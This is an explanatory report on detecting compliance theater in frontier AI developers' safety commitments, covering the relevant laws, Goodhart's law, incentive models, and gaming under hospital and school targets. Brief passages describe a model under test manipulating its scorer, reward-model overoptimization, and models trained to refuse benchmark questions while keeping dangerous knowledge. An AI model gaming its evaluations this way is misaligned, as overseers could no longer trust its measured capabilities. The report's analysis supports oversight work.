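# Compliance Theater in AI Safety Commitments and How to Detect It

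## What developers promise and what outsiders can see

Compliance theater in AI safety, also called hollow compliance, is the practice of meeting the checkable terms of a safety commitment without achieving its purpose or seriously trying to. The commitments come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities and will protect or hold back the models that have them. The promises were voluntary at first, but California law has made some of them binding since January 2026, and other states are following.

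Outsiders see a developer's deliverables, meaning outputs they can check, such as a report on a website, a grant of access to a testing group, or a test result. They rarely watch the testing, and they do not attend the meeting where the company decides to release a model. A regulator or customer judging whether a developer's compliance is real usually starts from the deliverables and often has little else.

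### What a safety framework contains

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

In most safety frameworks, the developer first picks a danger, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what tools available in 2021 already gave them.

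To find out whether a model has reached that level, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation may be a set of exam questions, a practical task or an uplift trial, in which researchers measure how much better novices do a task when they have access to the model. A low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test, for example by giving it better instructions, useful tools and more attempts.

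If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has committed to safeguards, which are measures that reduce the model's risks. Some control how people can use the model, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and restricted access. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. At release, the developer publishes a system card (or model card) describing the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards.

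A judge who records only that a company has a "safety framework" learns little, because the label covers very different documents. All twelve in METR's comparison describe deployment safeguards and some form of oversight. Only nine contain capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. Cohere's framework addresses matters such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and METR does not count it among those with capability thresholds.

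### The main commitments and laws

Five texts contain most of what developers have promised or are required to do. The earliest is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* from 2023, which companies intended to follow until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text contains no procedure for deciding when that has happened, so it is unclear whether the commitments still apply in December 2026, when state laws cover some of those issues.

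At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By METR's count, four more companies have joined since. Signatories were last added to the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025.

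California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The duties described here come from the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement wording is in a bill introduced in January 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

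The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act is binding. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Instrument | Standing, December 2026 | Main deliverables | What the public sees | What officials see |
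|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Voluntary; end date unclear | Adversarial testing; a report on each significant new release | Tests the company thinks it responsible to disclose; known limitations | No fixed filing |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | The framework and how the company applies it, minus sensitive details | More detail, "as appropriate" |
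| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026; up to $1 million per violation | Framework; report at or before release; incident reports within 15 days | The framework; summaries of risk assessments and results; extent of outside testing | Incident reports; summaries of risk from the company's internal use of its models |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a registration filing | As in California, plus a list of registered developers | As in California, plus the registration filing |
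| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary route to showing compliance with a binding law | Framework; Model Report; serious incident reports | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and Model Report |

The heavier duties in California and New York fall on "large" frontier developers, companies with group revenue above $500 million a year that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain autonomous crimes or cyberattacks, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

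California law requires a large developer to write its own framework and follow it. The state enforces the framework, but the developer chooses most of its content. New York's wording is a little more demanding. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds, mitigations and other subjects, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. How much this difference will matter depends on New York's new oversight office, which can write further rules.

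To prepare for the start date, New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports. A second bill, proposed but not enacted, would impose daily fines, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A similar Illinois statute takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds outside audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

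The gap between public and official evidence is widest in Europe. A signatory to the EU code gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report that explains how its testers ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's capabilities. The report must include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs. The public may get a summary with high-level descriptions. A journalist and an AI Office official can therefore reach different verdicts on the same release, even if both are careful.

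### When compliance becomes theater

Compliance theater requires three conditions together:

- The developer has met the terms that the judge can check.
- The developer has neither achieved the safety purpose behind those terms nor seriously tried to.
- The judge's method would give the same result whether or not the developer had served that purpose.

Under the condition about the judge's method, the same conduct can be theater to one observer and not to another. Suppose a developer tests a model for biological danger with poor elicitation, gets a low score, and writes in its system card that the model stayed below the threshold. Someone who reads only the card cannot distinguish this test from a rigorous one. An official with the elicitation notes and a random sample of the model's answers might spot the weakness in an hour.

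Compliance theater does not require intent to deceive. A team under deadline pressure can fill in a template that nobody has thought hard about, and the result has as little substance as a deliberate evasion. The label also applies to individual commitments, since the same company can carefully protect its model weights and publish an empty report on biology in the same month.

Three other situations can look similar from outside, and a judge should keep them apart from theater because they call for different responses.

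In an **open breach**, the developer misses the checkable term itself. If a large developer releases a new frontier model in California and publishes no report, anyone can notice, and the attorney general can sue. The Seoul deadline may have produced real cases. Six of the original sixteen signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not among the twelve companies that METR lists as having published frameworks. METR may apply a stricter test of what counts than the companies do. But a signatory that published nothing suitable by the deadline openly broke its promise, which is a different fault from publishing something hollow.

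**An honest attempt that fails.** A developer can run demanding tests with skilled people and still miss a dangerous ability that users discover after release. California's ban on materially misleading statements about risk exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It may be hard to tell an honest failure from a test run for show using the system card alone. The developer's response is often more informative. Under the EU code, a signatory must update its Model Report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that new facts have materially undermined its case for the model's safety, so failing to do so counts against it.

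California requires frontier developers below its revenue threshold to publish a short release report with items such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A developer that publishes every required item has complied in full, even if critics think the legislature should have required more.

The boundary is harder to draw when a developer writes its own modest promise to satisfy a more ambitious one. In Seoul, the signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. A company could respond with a framework so loose that no plausible model would ever trigger it, and then follow that framework exactly. It would have kept its own promise but might still be engaged in theater with respect to the Seoul pledge. Anyone judging whether a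 developer honored its commitment therefore has to specify which commitment they mean.

The EU code seems to have been written with this problem in mind. Signatories accept that all the commitments should be read in light of the goal of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the code covers. They also accept that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. These two clauses allow a regulator to examine whether a signatory is assessing and mitigating those risks, even when its paperwork is complete.

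In practice compliance theater takes three standard forms:

- **A punctual but thin report:** the developer publishes on release day, but leaves out the methods and results that a reader would need to assess its claims.
- **Access to the wrong version:** an outside evaluator tests one checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training, and the developer releases another.
- **A test chosen because the model will pass it:** the developer reports a true result from an evaluation that could hardly have turned out badly.

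California's reporting duty leaves some room for each of these. The developer must publish the report before or at release, which is easy to verify, but the report need only contain "summaries" of the risk assessments and their results. It must state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but the law doesn't expressly require it to identify the checkpoint they tested. The assessments follow the developer's own framework, so the developer has a large say in what it tests and how. None of this is evidence that any company takes advantage of this room.

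### Why judges rely on outputs at all

Secrecy is one obstacle to examining a developer's conduct directly, and some of it is justified. Publishing a biology test in full could spread dangerous knowledge, and a detailed description of a filter helps people get around it. Other secrecy protects the business. All five texts let developers withhold some information, and outsiders can't tell whether an omission was necessary or just convenient. California lawmakers tried to limit this problem by requiring a developer that redacts a required document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the redacted one.

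Repeating a dangerous-capability evaluation is also expensive for outsiders. An analyst can read a system card in an afternoon, but a repeat evaluation requires specialists, computing power and the developer's cooperation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, notes that much of the relevant expertise sits inside the companies. New York is trying to build its own capacity through a new center at Binghamton University, which will evaluate AI systems and help review companies' frameworks. The center has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers.

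People with opposed interests also need evidence they can all accept. An attorney general who seeks a penalty has to show a court that the developer missed a duty. A company that spends heavily on testing wants to know that its rivals carry the same burden. They can agree on whether a document appeared by a given date much more easily than on whether a safety team took its work seriously. In SB 53, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". It also told the state's Department of Technology that, when recommending changes to which companies and models the law covers, it should consider whether parties other than the developer can verify whether a company or model is covered. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety and accountability.

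Relying on outputs is defensible as a starting point. Singer and colleagues write that California trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. A published claim gives the verifier something definite to test. In California, a large developer risks a penalty if it makes a materially misleading statement about following its framework. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Officials can compare this inside account with the published one, but the report is exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never know it exists.

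## Why rewarding a visible output can reduce safety

Goodhart's law is the observation that rewarding people for meeting a measure makes the measure less informative. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated it in a footnote to a 1975 conference paper, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, which is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

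*Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) describes the failure that led to the footnote. In 1970 Goodhart had found a fairly stable relationship between the British public's demand for money and incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue that it could drop direct limits on lending and rely on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, though it held up for a narrower measure. Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the new rules, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest. He noticed that in most developed countries the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's chosen indicator.

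A regulator of frontier developers is in a similar position. It wants safe models, but what it can see and reward are deliverables.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and who accepts anything that scores above a threshold on the proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link between the proxy and the goal.

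In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raised it. Suppose a ministry grades fifty system cards on how well they describe safety testing and buys from the developer with the best grade. That grade partly reflects real testing and partly reflects a good writer or a generous grader. The ministry should expect the winner's testing to be worse than the grade suggests, though probably still better than average. Every inexact measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest of the four kinds of Goodhart effect to beat, because a buyer can use Bayes' rule to discount a high score in advance.

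Extremal Goodhart appears at scores far outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Among system cards that report between five and twenty evaluations, a longer list may well mean that the developer examined more dangers. A card that lists three hundred is perhaps full of near-copies of the same test, and experience with ordinary cards is little help in interpreting it. The assumption that longer lists cover more dangers may have been too simple all along, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the relationship may change beyond some point.

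In causal Goodhart, a regulator's own intervention breaks the link between a visible output and the safety work behind it, which can happen even if the regulator understood that link perfectly. Careful testing teams tend to write long methods sections because they have more to describe. If a regulator notices this and makes long methods sections compulsory, every developer will write them, but only the teams that were already careful will have careful testing to describe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained against an automatic scorer, describes a parallel in training. If informative answers happen to be long, the scorer may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

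Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Suppose the regulator always judges biological risk by one published set of questions. A developer that knows this can train its model to refuse those questions, which lowers the measured risk even though the model keeps the knowledge. The agent could also be the model under test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this possibility out because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their scorer, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

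Regressional, extremal and causal failures would occur even if every developer shared the regulator's goals. Adversarial failure requires a difference in goals, but that difference may be ordinary, such as a product team caring more about the launch date than the regulator does. An uninformative report is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

### When optimizing a proxy is harmless

Selecting on an imperfect proxy often does no harm, and recent mathematical work gives some conditions under which this is true. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They study how the average value of G, among cases where M exceeds a threshold m, changes as m rises.

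| Outcome | What happens as the bar rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy stops tracking the goal, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The outcome is benign when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. If the two are also unrelated, the average goal above a high bar is approximately

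m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

If the variance in safety is twice the variance in the scoring error, the average safety of products that pass is two-thirds of the required score. A buyer who demands higher scores therefore keeps getting safer products. But the scores become useless for ranking the top candidates, because the correlation between score and safety among them tends to zero as the required score rises.

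The result changes when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score among the top scorers goes with less of the goal. In safety reporting, errors should stay small if a grade adds up many items, each worth a limited number of points. They could become very large if a single trick can raise the score without limit, such as listing more evaluations under a rule that gives a point for each one.

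The result also depends on where large errors occur, not only on the shape of their tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. If the smallest possible error is 1, the average goal at a bar of m shrinks roughly as 1/m^(k−1), where k is larger for lighter tails. At a bar of 10, the average goal is about 1/100 for k = 3 and 1/1,000 for k = 4, so the lighter tail is worse. A regulator would face something like this if the developers with the weakest testing also inflated their reports most.

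These results assume that nobody is gaming the proxy. That assumption is reasonable for a researcher who ranks old system cards by a method no developer knew about, but much less so for a regulator who announces the method in advance.

### A measured task and a hidden one

Developers who know what earns a reward can shift effort toward it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this with an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks, as when teachers are paid by test scores. Pay encourages the worker to work harder, but it also shifts attention among the tasks. The worker does some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it, as many teachers do. Whether rewarding the measured task harms the unmeasured one depends on how much harder or easier effort on one makes effort on the other.

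A small example puts a developer in the worker's place. Let r be reporting effort, which outsiders can see, and let h be hidden safety work, such as careful elicitation. Outsiders give the developer a reward of b for each unit of r, in the form of contracts, praise or avoided fines. The developer also values each unit of h at 1 for its own reasons. The two kinds of work together cost r²/2 + h²/2 + rh/2. The last part, the cross term, makes each kind of work more expensive as the developer does more of the other. The developer therefore maximizes

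br + h − r²/2 − h²/2 − rh/2.

At the best choice, one more unit of either kind of work costs exactly what it brings in:

b = r + h/2  and  1 = h + r/2.

Putting r = b − h/2 into the equation for h gives 1 = 0.75h + b/2, and so

h = (1 − b/2)/0.75  and  r = (b − 1/2)/0.75.

These formulas hold for rewards between 0.5 and 2. The developer does no reporting below that range and no hidden work above it. The table also gives results for a cross term of −rh/2, which represents reporting that makes hidden work easier.

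| Reward b | r, work competes | h, work competes | r, reporting helps | h, reporting helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When visible and hidden work compete, raising the reward from 0.5 to 2 eliminates hidden work, even though total effort doubles from 1 to 2. An outsider who could see the reports, or even the whole safety budget, would probably conclude that the reward had worked.

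A legal minimum on reporting has a similar effect. If the law requires this developer to do one unit of reporting (r = 1), it chooses h so that 1 = h + r/2. This gives h = 0.5, half of what it would choose with no reporting.

The harm also depends on whether the developer itself values h. A developer that places no value on h does no hidden work at any reward, so reporting has none to displace. The harm occurs at developers that would have done the hidden work anyway.

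### Do the two kinds of work compete?

The harmful result depends on assuming that reporting and hidden work draw on the same people. If the cross term is c × rh, each extra unit of reward changes hidden work by −c/(1 − c²), as long as the developer is doing some of both. In the example c is 0.5, so each extra unit of reward reduces hidden work by two-thirds of a unit. If c is zero, hidden work stays at 1 however large the reward.

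Testing and reporting seem likely to compete for staff time in the weeks before a release, when the few specialists who can run a biology evaluation are also the ones who can describe it. Competition seems less likely over a year at a rich company that can hire more staff. As a partial remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A developer could employ separate people to write reports, but writers who never see the tests may produce the thin reports that outsiders complain about, and testers and writers may still compete for money and management time.

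The theory does not determine how large c is at a particular company, but an investigator with access to staffing records could get some idea by checking whether testing hours fell as a report came due.

Reporting can also raise hidden work. Someone who has to write down how many attempts the model got at each task may discover that a broken tool spoiled half the runs, and the team can then repair the test. With a cross term of −rh/2, the same derivation gives

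h = (1 + b/2)/0.75  and  r = (b + 1/2)/0.75,

and a larger reward now increases both. The content of a reporting duty may decide which case applies. The EU code's requirement to include random samples of test inputs and outputs forces someone to retrieve the real records, which gives the team a chance to notice faults. Staff can fill in a generic template without opening the test logs at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should sometimes pay a fixed wage and not reward the measured task. They prove this for a job that is worthless without the unmeasured task. In the example with competing work, ignoring risk, their general formula sets the best reward at the value to outsiders of a unit of reporting minus half the value to them of a unit of hidden work. If both units are worth 1, the best reward is 0.5, and the developer reports nothing.

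Nobody in the example uses a report to catch a negligent developer, so this is not a case against disclosure laws.

### Proxy compliance and the role of evidence

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) treats disclosure as the visible output. Its model has a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer that buys and uses it. The regulator is a fixed set of rules and penalties, not a player that makes choices.

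The vendor moves first, choosing the system's auditability (how easily others can inspect it) and mitigation (the work that reduces harm). The deployer sees both choices, adopts the system if its auditability meets a required minimum, and decides how closely to monitor it. If the system then causes harm, the regulator can penalize the vendor only if someone has produced usable evidence. Lock-in, meaning how hard it is for the deployer to switch vendors, weakens monitoring because evidence is less useful to a deployer that cannot credibly threaten to leave.

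A vendor needs auditability to win the sale, but auditability also creates evidence that can be used against the vendor. Once the vendor reaches the required minimum, more auditability costs money and raises the expected penalty, so the vendor stops there. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance if the vendor also does less mitigation than would be best for society.

The vendor's mitigation e, up to the point where no risk of harm remains, is

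e = (λF/k) × (H + Δ).

Here λF is the scale of the penalty and k the cost of mitigation. H is the vendor's exposure to enforcement through its own auditability and the deployer's monitoring. Δ is the additional exposure from independent audits, which the vendor cannot limit by restricting access. If e* is the socially best level of mitigation, the vendor reaches it once

Δ ≥ k × e*/λF − H.

Accountability replaces proxy compliance when this condition holds. Because H is never negative, an audit exposure of k × e*/λF is always enough to meet it, however strong the lock-in.

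In the paper's example, the probability of harm is 0.6 without mitigation, and reducing it to zero would be best for society. With strong lock-in and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it only to 0.37. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27. Adding independent audits with Δ = 1 lowers it to zero, although a Δ of about 0.42 would be enough.

The numbers are not estimates for any real market. The model describes ordinary AI procurement, with a single vendor and no concern for future reputation, so it applies only loosely to frontier safety pledges. It may also be too optimistic, because its deployer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done, while outsiders judging a frontier developer usually cannot.

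The audit threshold depends heavily on the penalty, which the example sets equal to the social cost of the harm. If the penalty were half as large, the required Δ would rise to about 1.02, which no audit could achieve if Δ were simply a probability of detection. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage that its law uses as a threshold for catastrophe. A developer might also face several fines, lawsuits and lost customers. But in this model, better audits backed by that fine alone would hardly change its incentives. Burnat and Davidson find that liability tied directly to harm increases mitigation even when the vendor controls most of the other evidence. Incident reports also help if they reach the regulator in a usable form.

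In Burnat and Davidson's model, reporting and mitigation do not compete for staff, so hollow compliance can arise even where the cross term in the two-task example is zero. A stricter disclosure rule reduces hidden work in the two-task example when the tasks compete, but it increases mitigation in their model because the vendor expects the regulator to use what it discloses. In their example, with no independent audits and extreme lock-in, raising the disclosure floor from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise mitigation from 0.18 to 0.39.

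Which answer is more accurate for a given duty depends largely on whether an enforcer could use the disclosed material to prove neglect. Test logs might make that possible, but a list of evaluation names almost certainly would not. Independent audits raise the same issue. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can itself become proxy compliance, and an audit done for show adds little to Δ.

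## What hospital and school targets show about gaming

Hospitals and schools provide the best-measured evidence of how people respond when their rewards depend on a number. Both keep thousands of records a year, and researchers have compared the reported numbers with patient surveys, death records and supervised retests. They found widespread gaming, but also that one heavily gamed target probably saved lives.

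### Three kinds of gaming in English health care

From 2001, the British government published a yearly star rating for each National Health Service organization in England, based on about 50 measures. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares this system with Soviet production targets and describes three kinds of gaming common under those targets.

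Ratchet effects arise when an authority bases next year's target on this year's result. Managers who expect to stay in their jobs then have a reason not to do too well. The economist Alec Nove wrote that a wise Soviet director met 105% of the plan but never 125%.

Threshold effects arise when everyone faces the same fixed limit. Organizations that miss it try harder, and those well inside it can let their performance slip, so results cluster around the limit. An authority can reduce this clustering by basing each organization's target on its own past results, but this strengthens the ratchet effect, in which organizations hold back to avoid a harder target next time.

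Output distortion means meeting the target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. One major English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to its incident records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Bevan and Hood also count distorted reporting as output distortion, where staff change the record without changing the service.

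From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some services managed only about 40%, but after the target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. Inspectors then found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The corrected records showed a spike at eight minutes, while in unaltered records the number of calls fell unevenly as response times grew longer. Services also had some freedom over which calls counted, and the share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

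Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than that, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. Bevan and Hood report that departures peaked at the four-hour mark. Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. To meet a related rule that patients must have a bed within 12 hours, staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

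Hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients in 2004–05 met the four-hour limit, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Patients can misremember a wait, so the survey cannot show how many records were wrong. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter, though probably by less than the official numbers implied.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations gamed their targets. They could not say how much of the national improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. Without an audit, a report that an organization has met its target fits four different situations:

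- The service is good in every respect.
- The measured work is good, but unmeasured work has suffered.
- Staff have met the letter of the target in a way that defeats its purpose.
- The numbers are false.

Compliance theater is closest to meeting the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. Someone who sees only the reported number cannot rule out the other three possibilities.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

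*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. Jacob and Levitt based the estimate on students' answers to every question on the city's standardized tests from 1993 to 2000, then checked their method with a retest.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two statistical signs of cheating. The first was a large jump in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain, or a fall, the next year. Altering answers raises a score without teaching the student anything, so the improvement should not last. The second was a suspicious pattern in the answers, such as many students giving the same answers to a run of questions, or a class missing easy questions and getting hard ones right.

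Either sign can have an innocent cause. An excellent teacher can produce a jump in scores, and students who have spent months on the same material may answer alike. Jacob and Levitt therefore relied on how often the two signs appeared together. Among classes with unremarkable answer sheets, large score swings became only slightly more common as the answers became more suspicious. They extended this trend to the most suspicious classes to predict how many would have large swings without cheating. The actual number was much higher, and they attributed the difference to cheating. Their estimate ranged from 3.4% to 5.6% of classes, depending on the cutoffs for "large" and "suspicious".

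The true rate of cheating was probably higher, because the method missed many cases when Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by altering answer sheets. It caught only 4% of cases when they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, and fewer than 60% when they corrected six answers for half the class. It produced few false positives, flagging only 2% of the simulated classes in which good teaching had raised half the students' scores by six questions.

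In spring 2002 the school system let them retest more than 100 classrooms, a few weeks after the original test and under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives average reading gains since spring 2001, in the test's score units.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | No retest |
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
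| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and math combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In math, classes with suspicious answers had gained 30.0 points and apparently well-taught classes 28.8, so anyone comparing gains alone would have rated them about equally. The retest separated the two groups, with the suspicious classes keeping 19.3 points of their gain and the well-taught classes keeping 25.5.

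Cheating increased where the pressure was greatest. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national reading norms, and it began holding back students with low scores. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or better ones, which were in little danger from either policy. An investigator with limited time should therefore start with the organizations that would have failed, or nearly failed, without cheating.

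### The bunching test

Bunching is an unnatural cluster of results just on the passing side of a limit, like the spike in the corrected ambulance times. Economists developed a formal test for it in research on taxes, and *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) applied that test to the four-hour target. Like the Chicago method, the test uses data that gaming should not have affected to predict what the data it may have affected would look like without gaming.

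1. Count the results in narrow, equal intervals. Gruber and colleagues used ten-minute intervals of waiting time.
2. Set aside the intervals near the limit, where the target could have changed the counts. They set aside waits between 180 and 400 minutes.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining counts.
4. Extend the curve across the gap to predict how many results would fall in each interval if there were no target.
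5. Subtract the predicted counts from the observed ones.

Suppose a hospital's curve predicts 60 waits ending in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit, but its records show 210, an excess of 150. The invented counts below cover both sides of the limit.

| Wait in minutes | Predicted | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 221–230 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| 231–240 | 60 | 210 | +150 |
| 241–250 | 57 | 7 | −50 |
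| 251–260 | 54 | 14 | −40 |
| 261–270 | 51 | 21 | −30 |
| 271–280 | 48 | 28 | −20 |
| 281–290 | 45 | 35 | −10 |

Chance would typically move a count of 60 by about eight in either direction, so it cannot plausibly explain an excess of 150. The shortage beyond the four-hour limit also adds up to 150, as expected if 150 patients who would have waited longer left just before the limit, or if someone changed the records to show that they did. Those patients waited about 23 minutes less on average if the records are accurate, but no less if someone altered the times.

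The test assumes that the target has no effect on results far from the limit. If the target also led staff to hurry simple cases through in two hours, the fitted curve would already contain part of its effect. Gruber and colleagues varied the start of the excluded range from 160 to 200 minutes and got similar answers, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. A spike can also occur without gaming, for example when staff round times to the hour, so it helps to compare waits with those at a hospital that doesn't have the target. Waits at a major American hospital had no spike at four hours. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), an article from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, reports that more than 10% of patients in England left in the final ten minutes before the limit.

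### What an excess can mean

The 150 extra patients in the example may have received faster care. Alternatively, staff may have reclassified them, for instance by admitting them to a ward to stop the clock, or someone may have entered false times. The counts would be the same in all three cases, so an investigator needs other data to tell them apart.

Falsified waiting times can sometimes be detected from their last digits. Genuine waits should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, but a clerk who keeps changing 243 minutes to 239 creates too many nines. Gruber and colleagues applied this check to English emergency records from 2011 to 2013 and concluded that fewer than 1% were likely to be false. They also point out that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. A hospital willing to falsify records could have altered a few more and passed.

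An investigator can detect reclassification by looking at what happened to the patients afterwards. Gruber and colleagues found that the target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%, but patients did not spend significantly longer in hospital or have significantly more procedures. Many of the extra admissions therefore seem to have been made just to meet the target. They raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%.

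Faster care should improve patients' health, and the best evidence of any improvement comes from records the hospital does not control, such as the official death records Gruber and colleagues used.

### How a gamed target can still do good

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for harmful side effects of the four-hour target at all 155 hospital trusts, the organizations that run hospitals in England. They divided the possible harms into gaming and effort substitution, meaning less work on whatever the target leaves out. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the harms that critics had predicted.

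This is hard to reconcile with Bevan and Hood's list of abuses, but both accounts could be right about the years they cover, because they used different kinds of evidence. Bevan and Hood collected incidents from inspections, audits and surveys of doctors, which show that the abuses happened but not how much harm they did overall. A study of every trust can detect a large national effect but may miss a practice confined to a few hospitals.

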